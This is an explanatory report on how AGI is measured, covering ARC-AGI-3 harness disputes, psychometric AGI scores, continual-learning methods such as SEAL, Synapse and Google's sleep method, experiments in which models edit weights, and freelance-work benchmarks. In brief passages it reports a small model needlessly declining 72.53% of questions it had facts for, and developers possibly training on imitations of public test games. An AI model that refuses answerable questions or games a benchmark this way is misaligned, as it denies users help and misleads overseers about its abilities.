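OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each setting helped.

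According to The Decoder, ARC Prize at first defended leaving company-specific settings out of its official scores, saying this kept the comparison fair. When Astra came out, the foundation tested it with and without such settings, and it now plans to publish both kinds of result.

Astra's results suggest that OpenAI was right about the importance of memory. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off. On games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and took less than a third of the time.

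With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%). With reasoning off, the model may do its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

### Which harness gives a fair comparison with people

OpenAI argues that its models learn to play while able to see their earlier reasoning, and that its customers use them this way. Human testers remembered why they had made their last move, and would surely have done worse if they had forgotten everything but a few notes after each turn.

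ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. A shared interface also makes it possible to compare models from different companies, whereas the Provider Adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

The foundation has another reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on bp35. Much of the skill had come from the people who wrote the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported about 99% on the public games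 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The team's harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. The team also replayed games that went badly with Opus 4.8 using Fable 5, and kept the better score. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

This objection is a good one against harnesses designed for these games, but a weak one against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no advice about the games and which any developer can turn on. The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, while the Standard harness is better for comparing one model with another. Neither matches human conditions exactly, because a model can reread recent screens cell by cell, while people had to rely on memory without a notepad.

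The choice of harness matters less if Astra is compared with an average person. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on harder games, already above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. The outcome depends on the harness only if Astra is compared with the median successful player, which is a higher standard.

### How Astra played

Astra's notes were more precise than those of earlier models. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record the rules, the positions of objects and its plans. In s5i5, a game with parts that change length, one plan reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, which lists in order the changes Astra planned to make to the parts with colours 8 and 10. In another game, it noted the turn, its position, its direction and that it was carrying nothing.

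ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, predicting patrols and checking its predictions against the game. People in the study had no such tools, so this run is better evidence of what Astra can do with a computer than of how it compares with people.

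With the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The overall score can't show this lead because each game's score is capped at 100%.

Before launch, the ARC Prize foundation thought action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because even a model that eventually won would have to explore much more than a person. It now says this is true only of programs that try moves more or less blindly. The best models tend either to misunderstand a game and fail, or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

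The human figures probably understate how efficient people can be. The bonus was for finishing games, and people had limited time, so it often made sense to try a move and see what happened. A model is not penalised for thinking longer, which favours planning over experiment. Even so, people who tried to save moves would have to use about half as many to match Astra.

With its weights frozen, Astra learned unfamiliar games from fewer moves than most of the people who succeeded at them needed. This counts against the view that models are good at many things only because their training data covered them.

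### What the games leave out

Astra may have been trained on similar games. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, more than a year before Astra, and people and programs have since played the public games about a million times. A developer could have generated thousands of imitations and trained on them. ARC Prize believes this happened with the grid puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it, but it doesn't accuse OpenAI of doing so in its analysis of Astra. The differences between the public and hidden games would limit the benefit, but practice in exploring small grid games and guessing their rules might still help with both. If so, Astra's result would be weaker evidence of how it handles new kinds of problem. The human testers had presumably played video games before too, though not thousands designed to resemble the test.

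Action efficiency also measures only what a player does after the game begins. Astra's earlier training doesn't lower its score, although the relevant part of that training would count against Astra under Chollet's definition of intelligence. The result is therefore compatible with Dwarkesh's argument about how much training data models need.

The games are also much simpler than most of life. ARC Prize notes that the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and that every game has a fixed goal. The median attempt at a game in the human study took seven minutes. In real work, people often have to decide what the goal should be, and may not find out for months whether they chose well.

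ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. When Astra got such a score, the foundation called the model a "step-function change" but repeated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and these games cover only a small range of skills. Because the foundation stated this limit in advance, it can't fairly be accused of changing its standard after the result, although it had to abandon its prediction about action efficiency.

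ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Its results page, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists only the three existing versions of its benchmark.

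## Tests built on the psychology of human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests a small range of skills, whereas psychologists who measure human intelligence give short tests of many different abilities, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for pictures. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the psychologists' approach to AI. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and turns this definition into a score from 0 to 100%. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

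### From human abilities to an AGI score

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. Later psychologists gave large sets of tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well or badly. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises about a century of this work. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it to some degree.

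Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to choose ten broad abilities, leaving out physical skills, and made each worth 10% of the score. Each ability has several smaller tests with fixed pass marks. Arithmetic, for example, is worth 2%, half for calculations with numbers up to five digits long and half for word problems. For part of the reasoning score, models complete visual patterns in Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test. They get half marks for beating the median person and full marks for reaching the 90th percentile.

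The table gives the results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
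| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
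| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores date from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models. Anyone can try most of the tests on a newer model, but the Raven's puzzles are private, so outsiders can't reproduce that part of the score exactly.

GPT-6 Astra would probably score higher than GPT-5, but its success at ARC-AGI-3 might add very little to its score. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, which the framework measures with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player is told only whether each choice was right and has to work out the rule for sorting the cards, which later changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this test as related to ARC-AGI-3, but it counts for only 1% of the total.

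### What the memory test requires

The tests of long-term memory storage check whether a model retains what it has experienced. In one, a model reads a new 3,000-word story and has to answer questions about its plot and characters after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In others, it has to recall a phone number, use a cipher it has learned, or still follow a user's instruction to use the Oxford comma a week after receiving it.

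The tester must ask the questions in a new session with external tools such as internet search turned off, so a long context window doesn't help. Hendrycks and colleagues count recall of a story that is still in the window as working memory. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses one strength to cover for a missing ability. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and in the researchers' view won't be enough for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

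They have a similar objection to search, which can make up for a model's unreliable recall of its training data but doesn't give the model a lasting record of its own experiences. A model can't look up what a user asked for last Tuesday unless that conversation was saved.

A product that saves notes about its users and adds them to later conversations is a less clear case. It might well pass the Oxford comma test, but the rules don't settle whether its notes count as an external tool. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) finds that memory remains largely external to the model, so the answer could greatly change a current system's score.

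Some of the memory tests are also very hard for people. In one, a model sees a set of 10 to 20 words and must recall at least 90% of them after the same delay, while adding few wrong ones. Most well-educated adults would surely fail. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area they test, which goes beyond having a college degree. Because an ordinary graduate would also score below 100%, GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of a graduate's abilities.

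### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind released a framework designed to measure people's actual scores. They argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover all of human cognition.

Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is unsure. Executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these eight.

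Researchers would first test an AI system on many private tasks for each faculty, and an outside party would check the tasks and results. They would then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they would plot a profile of the percentage of people the system beats at each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 10% at memory.

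Burnell and colleagues would expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Probably only a small minority of people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one person in 1,024, but they are related, so it is higher.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and judge its memory by how well it works rather than by how it stores information, so built-in notes would presumably count as memory. They admit that tools can spoil a test, because a system that looks up historical events online isn't showing that it remembers them.

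No one has yet used the framework to publish a profile of a real AI system, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical ones. To fill the largest gaps in testing, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes a new test that won the prize for executive functions.

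### What the average hides

GPT-5's total of 57% is an average, and an average can hide a missing ability. Its scores as a percentage of the maximum for each ability give an arithmetic mean of

$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57$$

In an arithmetic mean, strength in mathematics can make up for having no memory. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so one zero brings the result down to zero:

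$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30} = 0$$

The geometric mean has the opposite fault. If GPT-5 scored 1% of the maximum for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39%, although its memory would still be almost useless.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a compromise. He uses a family of averages that includes both of these:

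$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ are the ten scores, and $p$ determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Negative values penalise weaknesses even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

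Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score to keep the calculation from breaking down. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than zero. Using a billionth instead would have given about 8%.

Fourati notes that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and takes this as support for his measure. But the best models now score above 90% on those puzzles. A model that can't store memories would score just under 40% on Fourati's measure even with perfect scores for everything else, so if the best models still can't store memories, their scores on the two tests no longer match.

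Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. This helps, but the individual scores are averages too. GPT-5's 6% for hearing comes entirely from recognising speech and speaking well. The model scored zero for distinguishing the sounds within words, for rhythm and for music.

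How much a missing ability matters also depends on the job. A model without lasting memory may be excellent at answering a single legal question but very poor at running a lawsuit for six months.

### Weights, validity and practice

The total also depends on the choice to weight all abilities equally. Counting memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's score to 52%, while counting knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics twice would raise it to 66%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody knows how important each ability is in an AI system, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Still, it seems odd that speed, which includes reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, counts as much as reasoning.

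A test designed for people also may not measure the same ability in a machine. Testing many people in the same way makes the procedure repeatable, but Aguilera Briones points out that this doesn't show a score means the same thing for an AI. Raven's matrices are informative about people because those who do well on them tend to do well on many other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that this may not hold for AI, so they treat the puzzles as a test of one kind of reasoning rather than of overall intelligence.

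*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined how closely models' abilities are related, using 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single general factor accounted for 90% of the variation between models, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything their developers work on, and this alone would make their scores rise together, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that models have a stronger form of general intelligence than people do. The tests also didn't cover lasting memory, vision or hearing, so they provide little evidence about the abilities where GPT-5 was weakest.

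On a set of four tests, the general factor's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But the later group has only four models, so this is very weak evidence of a change.

Practice on test material can also raise scores. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a study in which models had to find the faulty file from only a description of the bug. They succeeded far more often in the software projects used for a well-known programming test than in other projects, which suggests they had memorised some of the material.

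Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions or write similar new ones, and make many of their pass marks conditional on checks for memorisation. These measures should expose a model that has memorised answers, but they are less useful against one that has practised thousands of similar puzzles, as ARC Prize believes happened with its grids. DeepMind's plan to use private tasks in varied formats gives better protection, though a developer could still train a model on imitations once the general type of task became known.

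### Jagged abilities and a single threshold

There are doubts about the totals, but it is hard to dispute that GPT-5's profile is uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call it. It got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering a story from one session to the next. Margondai and colleagues find the same pattern elsewhere. In late 2023 the best model scored 39% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 65% for experts. Models overtook the experts within about a year, but robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

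The gaps can close quickly. Margondai and colleagues list the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles among people's more durable advantages over AI because models scored under 5% on them in early 2025. The top score has since reached 95.8%.

If abilities reach the human level at different times, the date when AI as a whole reaches it depends on the rule used. By the standard of *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 had reached it in mathematics and in reading and writing by 2025. A model that still forgets everything could meet a rule that requires only an average above some level. The strictest rule requires every ability to reach the human level, so the date depends on the weakest one, and by then the model would probably be far above people in many of the others.

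Hendrycks and colleagues treat self-improvement separately. They use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research and development without people. They expect it could arrive before or after AGI, so a takeoff might begin before the weakest ability catches up.

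## Whether models can keep learning after training

The brain's synapses change with experience, while a deployed model's weights stay fixed. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage reflects this difference, which Liu considers the most important gap. Researchers call it continual learning when a system gains lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing what it already knew.

Liu overstates the problem when he writes that models can't adapt to new information "without starting the entire training process from scratch". Developers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on new material. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. In-context learning, in which a model uses new information in its prompt, needs no further training. But developers can't yet reliably add knowledge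 to a model again and again without damaging what it learned earlier.

### How new training erases old

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when training on new material changes the weights those abilities depend on. Suppose a tiny model predicts the bill in a café:

$$\text{bill} = w_1 \times \text{coffees} + w_2 \times \text{cakes}$$

Both weights start at zero. The model first trains on an order of one coffee and one cake, which costs £6. Training raises the two weights equally until each is 3, and the prediction is right. Next, the model trains on a coffee alone, which costs £4. This order has no cake, so training changes only $w_1$, from 3 to 4. The model then gets the second order right, but it predicts £7 for the first.

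The model had enough weights to learn both orders. Setting $w_1$ to 4 and $w_2$ to 2 fits both, and training on the two together would have produced those values. The model forgot the first order because the second round of training didn't include it. Developers can mix old material into each new round, but this takes more computation as the amount of old material grows.

Another solution is to add new weights, which can protect old knowledge but may not combine it with the new. For example, we could freeze $w_1$ and $w_2$ at 3 and add a third weight that applies only to orders without cake. If the new weight is 1, the model gets both orders right. But it still counts each coffee as £3 when the order includes cake, so it predicts £9 for two coffees and a cake, which should cost £10.

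### Longer contexts, stored notes and fine-tuning

A long context window keeps the exact words of a document or conversation, but only until the session ends, so the model has to process the text again in each new session. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so training on a company handbook ten times takes about as much computation as reading it 30 times. A firm that put the handbook into a thousand conversations a day would exceed 30 readings within an hour, although providers can reduce the computation by reusing some of it when many requests share the same text.

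Notes last longer because the harness stores them outside the model. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with two such stores, one for recent prompts and responses and another for those that prove frequent or important. On a set of 310 prompts, the system found a match in its stores 47.7% of the time. Reusing an old answer saves work but doesn't make the system better at finding new ones. The system also loses anything it didn't write down or can't find again.

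A model can also fail to use notes in its prompt. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with methods that look up facts and add them to the prompt. The model averaged only 17.09% on questions about invented events, largely because it declined to answer 72.53% of the time, even when it had the relevant facts. This model is small and fairly old, though, and much stronger models scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when their earlier reasoning was kept.

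Fine-tuning puts new material into the weights, so later answers take no more computation than before. But a model may learn little this way. In a test reported in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a model answered questions about a passage that was not in its prompt. It got 31.9% right with no training on the passage and 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Developers also have to prepare the training data and check each new version for abilities it has lost.

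### Whether notes can replace skill

These substitutes are arguably good enough for most work, because much of what people learn in a new job is information that fits in a file, such as which supplier is always late and how the boss likes reports laid out. Notes even have some advantages over changing the weights. A company can keep each customer's notes separate and delete a mistake as soon as someone finds it, whereas removing one false fact from a model's weights without harming the rest is still an open research problem, according to Search Engine Journal. Frozen weights also mean that customers use the same model the company tested.

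The argument against relying on notes is that people get better at a job in ways they can't write down. Reading every book about the violin doesn't teach someone to play it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to people who can't form lasting memories, as Duffy did on Daily Nous. The comparison may understate the models' limitations, because some people with this condition get better at physical skills, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, without remembering that they practised. A model with notes has a record of the practice, but the practice hasn't improved its weights.

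Still, the line between notes and skill isn't sharp. An agent that writes and saves a working program for a task can do it faster and more reliably next time. A frontier model also starts with a lot of professional skill, so a law firm may only need it to learn the firm's documents. Notes are probably least useful for work that depends on judgement the model didn't acquire in training and that nobody can put into words or code. It is hard to say how much work is like this without watching models do the same job for months.

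### Training on rewritten facts

Ordinary fine-tuning may teach so little partly because a single passage states each fact only once, in one way. SEAL, a method that Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, has the model write several versions of its own training material from the passage. A program then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each version and tests the copies. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the versions that helped, so it gets better at writing material it can learn from.

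SEAL raised the score on the passage test to 46.7%, but it takes a lot of computation because judging each version requires a round of fine-tuning. Behrouz and colleagues, citing Zweiger and colleagues, also warn that repeated rounds of this kind of self-improvement can cause catastrophic forgetting.

Zheng and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed Synapse, a method that uses a larger model as a teacher. To test it, they needed facts that couldn't already be in any model's training data. Real news soon gets into training data, and false facts conflict with what a model has already learned. For example, if researchers teach a model that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, it isn't clear how the model should answer questions about the European football championship.

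They therefore built ParallelEvents, a set of invented but plausible events between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. It has 41 networks of connected facts, and people corrected about 35% of the entries to keep them consistent. Some questions are about a single fact, some require a chain of about three facts, and others are about an event's likely consequences.

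The teacher turns the facts into news articles of about 1,000 words, and the smaller model trains on them. It then learns from pairs of answers to prefer correct answers over ones that are outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. From some pairs, it learns to decline questions it has no basis for answering.

Synapse was 14.23 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods. Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 scored 73.67% with Synapse and 63.32% with one of the best alternatives, while Gemma 3 scored 79.07% with Synapse and 53.73% with the alternative. For exact numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed, looking them up sometimes worked better than relying on the updated model. Combining Synapse training with ten retrieved facts in the prompt gave the best results.

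These results are good evidence that a model can take in new facts after training and reason with them. They are weaker evidence of continual learning, because the main comparison used a single set of 542 facts, and the researchers haven't tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news.

### Memory that changes at several speeds

Google researchers have tried to design a model that keeps learning, instead of repeatedly fine-tuning an ordinary one. They published the idea, Nested Learning, in November 2025 along with a model called Hope.

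In a standard language model, the attention layers relate each token to the ones before it. Their working memory changes with every token and disappears at the end of the context. The feedforward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, don't change during use. Behrouz and colleagues describe these as the two extremes of how often parts of a model update.

Hope fills in the middle of the scale with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different intervals. In simplified form, a block with weights $\theta$ and an interval of $C$ tokens changes only once every $C$ tokens, according to

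$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \sum_{t=1}^{C} \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the correction suggested by token $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the size of the step. A block with an interval of 1,000 tokens updates ten times for every update of a block with an interval of 10,000. Fast blocks adapt quickly and soon forget, while slow blocks hold on to knowledge for longer. If a fast block loses something, the model can sometimes recover part of it from a slower one.

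This delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Behrouz and colleagues explain in their later paper on sleep that Hope still has to fit new knowledge into the same number of weights.

### Google's sleep method

The sleep method, which Google described in a June 2026 paper and a blog post on 27 October, gives new knowledge its own weights. During the wake phase, the model processes input and its fast blocks absorb it. Before a fast block updates and loses some of what it holds, the model stops taking input and goes through a phase of consolidation:

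1. The program works out the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It switches on a small group of unused weights, called an expert, in the next slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as a teacher and generates text. The updated model trains to behave as the teacher does, but only the new expert's weights can change.
4. The program applies the update and clears the temporary experts from the fast block, so that it can use their space again.

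Like the third weight in the café example, the new expert can store new knowledge without overwriting the old, but the two may stay separate. A second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, is meant to connect them. The model generates practice text about what it has recently learned, and the program sends the text through randomly chosen extra experts to mix in unrelated knowledge. The program keeps the most promising samples plus a few random ones, trains copies of the model on them, and rewards the samples that help, much as SEAL does.

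The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the passage test, in which the model has to answer from memory.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. The full method beats SEAL by only two or three points, and it still gets more than half the questions wrong.

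A test with two languages is more informative about forgetting. The model had to learn to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, neither of which was in its pretraining data. A standard model that learned only from its context did much worse when it studied both languages than when it studied one, and fell most of the way back to its original level. Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well when it studied both as when it studied each alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than learning from context in at least one of the languages.

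The method also improved mathematical reasoning a little. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on problems from a 2024 competition rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% after a standard form of reinforcement learning. In another test, the sleep method scored 80% on ARC puzzles and SEAL scored 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had left out those that seemed too hard for the model.

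The results are promising, but two languages and 200 passages are far less than a person learns in a year at work. The researchers set aside the extra weights in advance, so a model that kept learning long enough would presumably run out of them. Search Engine Journal notes that Google's post doesn't give the computing cost of a sleep cycle and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results. The new facts also came from documents, not from conversations with users.

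### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, two groups of researchers replaced training with a language model that examined the weights and decided what to change, using code it wrote.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published first, in a blog post on 2 November. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, Astra traced the repetition to two of the small model's layers and changed 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights. The small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

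Before the edit, only about 7% of answers finished, and a similar share were correct. So the small model could apparently solve nearly every problem on which it finished its answer. Astra removed a fault that was hiding this ability and didn't teach the model new mathematics. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, it made no significant difference.

Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model could do this to itself. The team, led from the University of Illinois, gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 graded answers to practice problems and a programming environment where it could read and change its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times in a session to test ideas, but the environment blocked ordinary training.

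In one session, the model compared its internal states during 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. The average difference between the two groups gave it a direction, $u$, that seemed to go with failing to stop. It then edited two matrices of weights in an early layer:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - 0.05\,u u^{\top} W$$

The edit removes 5% of $u u^{\top} W$, the part of the matrix's output that points along $u$. On 490 problems the model had never seen, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that only just passed the researchers' significance test.

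In a second version of the experiment, the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the eight reported sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in many layers and brought accuracy to 63.8%. Another gained 4.0 points, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the third gained 0.5 points, which wasn't significant.

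Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy kept rising over the eight sessions. But each session started again from the original weights, so the 6.6-point gain doesn't build on the earlier 4.0-point gain. If the sessions were independent, three gains would be in rising order by chance one time in six. To show that improvements accumulate, the researchers would need to start each session with the model from the previous one.

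As in the MIT experiment, the edits mostly help the model finish its answers. A second task is better evidence that the model can diagnose a problem. In a copy of the model, the researchers filled eight rows of one matrix with random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

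Among smaller versions of Qwen3.5, the 2-billion-parameter model made no edits, and the next two sizes ruined their own performance with random changes. Fan and colleagues infer that the ability appears as models get larger, but they tested only one family of models, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

Both experiments make it harder to argue, as Liu does, that a model's weights are rigid by nature. But a person's brain, besides correcting occasional faults, makes lasting changes from ordinary experience all day long, with little damage to existing knowledge. Neither group attempted this kind of continual learning.

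### Learning over a series of tasks

To measure continual learning, researchers need to give the same learner many tasks in order and test it on the old ones as well as the new. Let $a_{j,i}$ be its score on task $i$ after it has worked through the first $j$ tasks. After all $T$ tasks, the amount it has forgotten about task $i$ is

$$F_i = a_{i,i} - a_{T,i}$$

A good learner should keep $F_i$ low. If the tasks are related and about equally hard, it should also need less help or time with later ones, because it can use what it learned earlier.

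Google's language test measures forgetting across two languages ($T = 2$). Behrouz and colleagues also tested models on sorting text, such as questions from bank customers, into categories that arrive in stages. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives on all three datasets. These tests only compare methods with one another, and a comparison with people would be useful. Someone who studied Manchu and then Kalamang would surely forget some Manchu, so a model doesn't need perfect retention to match a person.

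ARC-AGI-3 has human players, and its levels build on one another, but it tests learning only within one short game. A better test of Liu's claim would have people and models fix 50 bugs, one after another, in the same unfamiliar software, with both allowed to keep notes. If the people got steadily faster while the models took as long on the last bug as on the first, notes would not be enough to make up for the models' frozen weights. If the models improved as much as the people did, the frozen weights would matter much less.

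### Models already in public use

Researchers still describe frozen weights as the normal state of a deployed model. Both Google papers call language models "largely static" after deployment, and Fan and colleagues write that a model "is trained once and frozen". These statements describe general practice and don't rule out exceptions. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's October post doesn't mention any plan to use the sleep method in a product. If a company started updating a model's weights between releases, outsiders might not be able to tell.

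A company can also train its next model on users' conversations with the current one. The product then learns from use, but only when a new version comes out, and what it learns is shared across all users.

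## Results in paid work and in research

ARC-AGI-3 and the tests based on psychology each measure a few abilities separately, while paid work usually needs many at once. If models have human-level general ability, they should be able to do whole jobs that people are paid to do, and perhaps make discoveries.

### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished work from freelancers, mostly through Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

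The agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The percentage of projects that pass is the automation rate.

Agents did very badly at first. In October 2025 the best one, Manus, passed about six projects, or 2.5%. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly succeeded on cheaper projects. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos that were supposed to last eight minutes lasted eight seconds.

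Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results up to July 2026, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, gives the ranking of 10 November.

| Results published | Agent or model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
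| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

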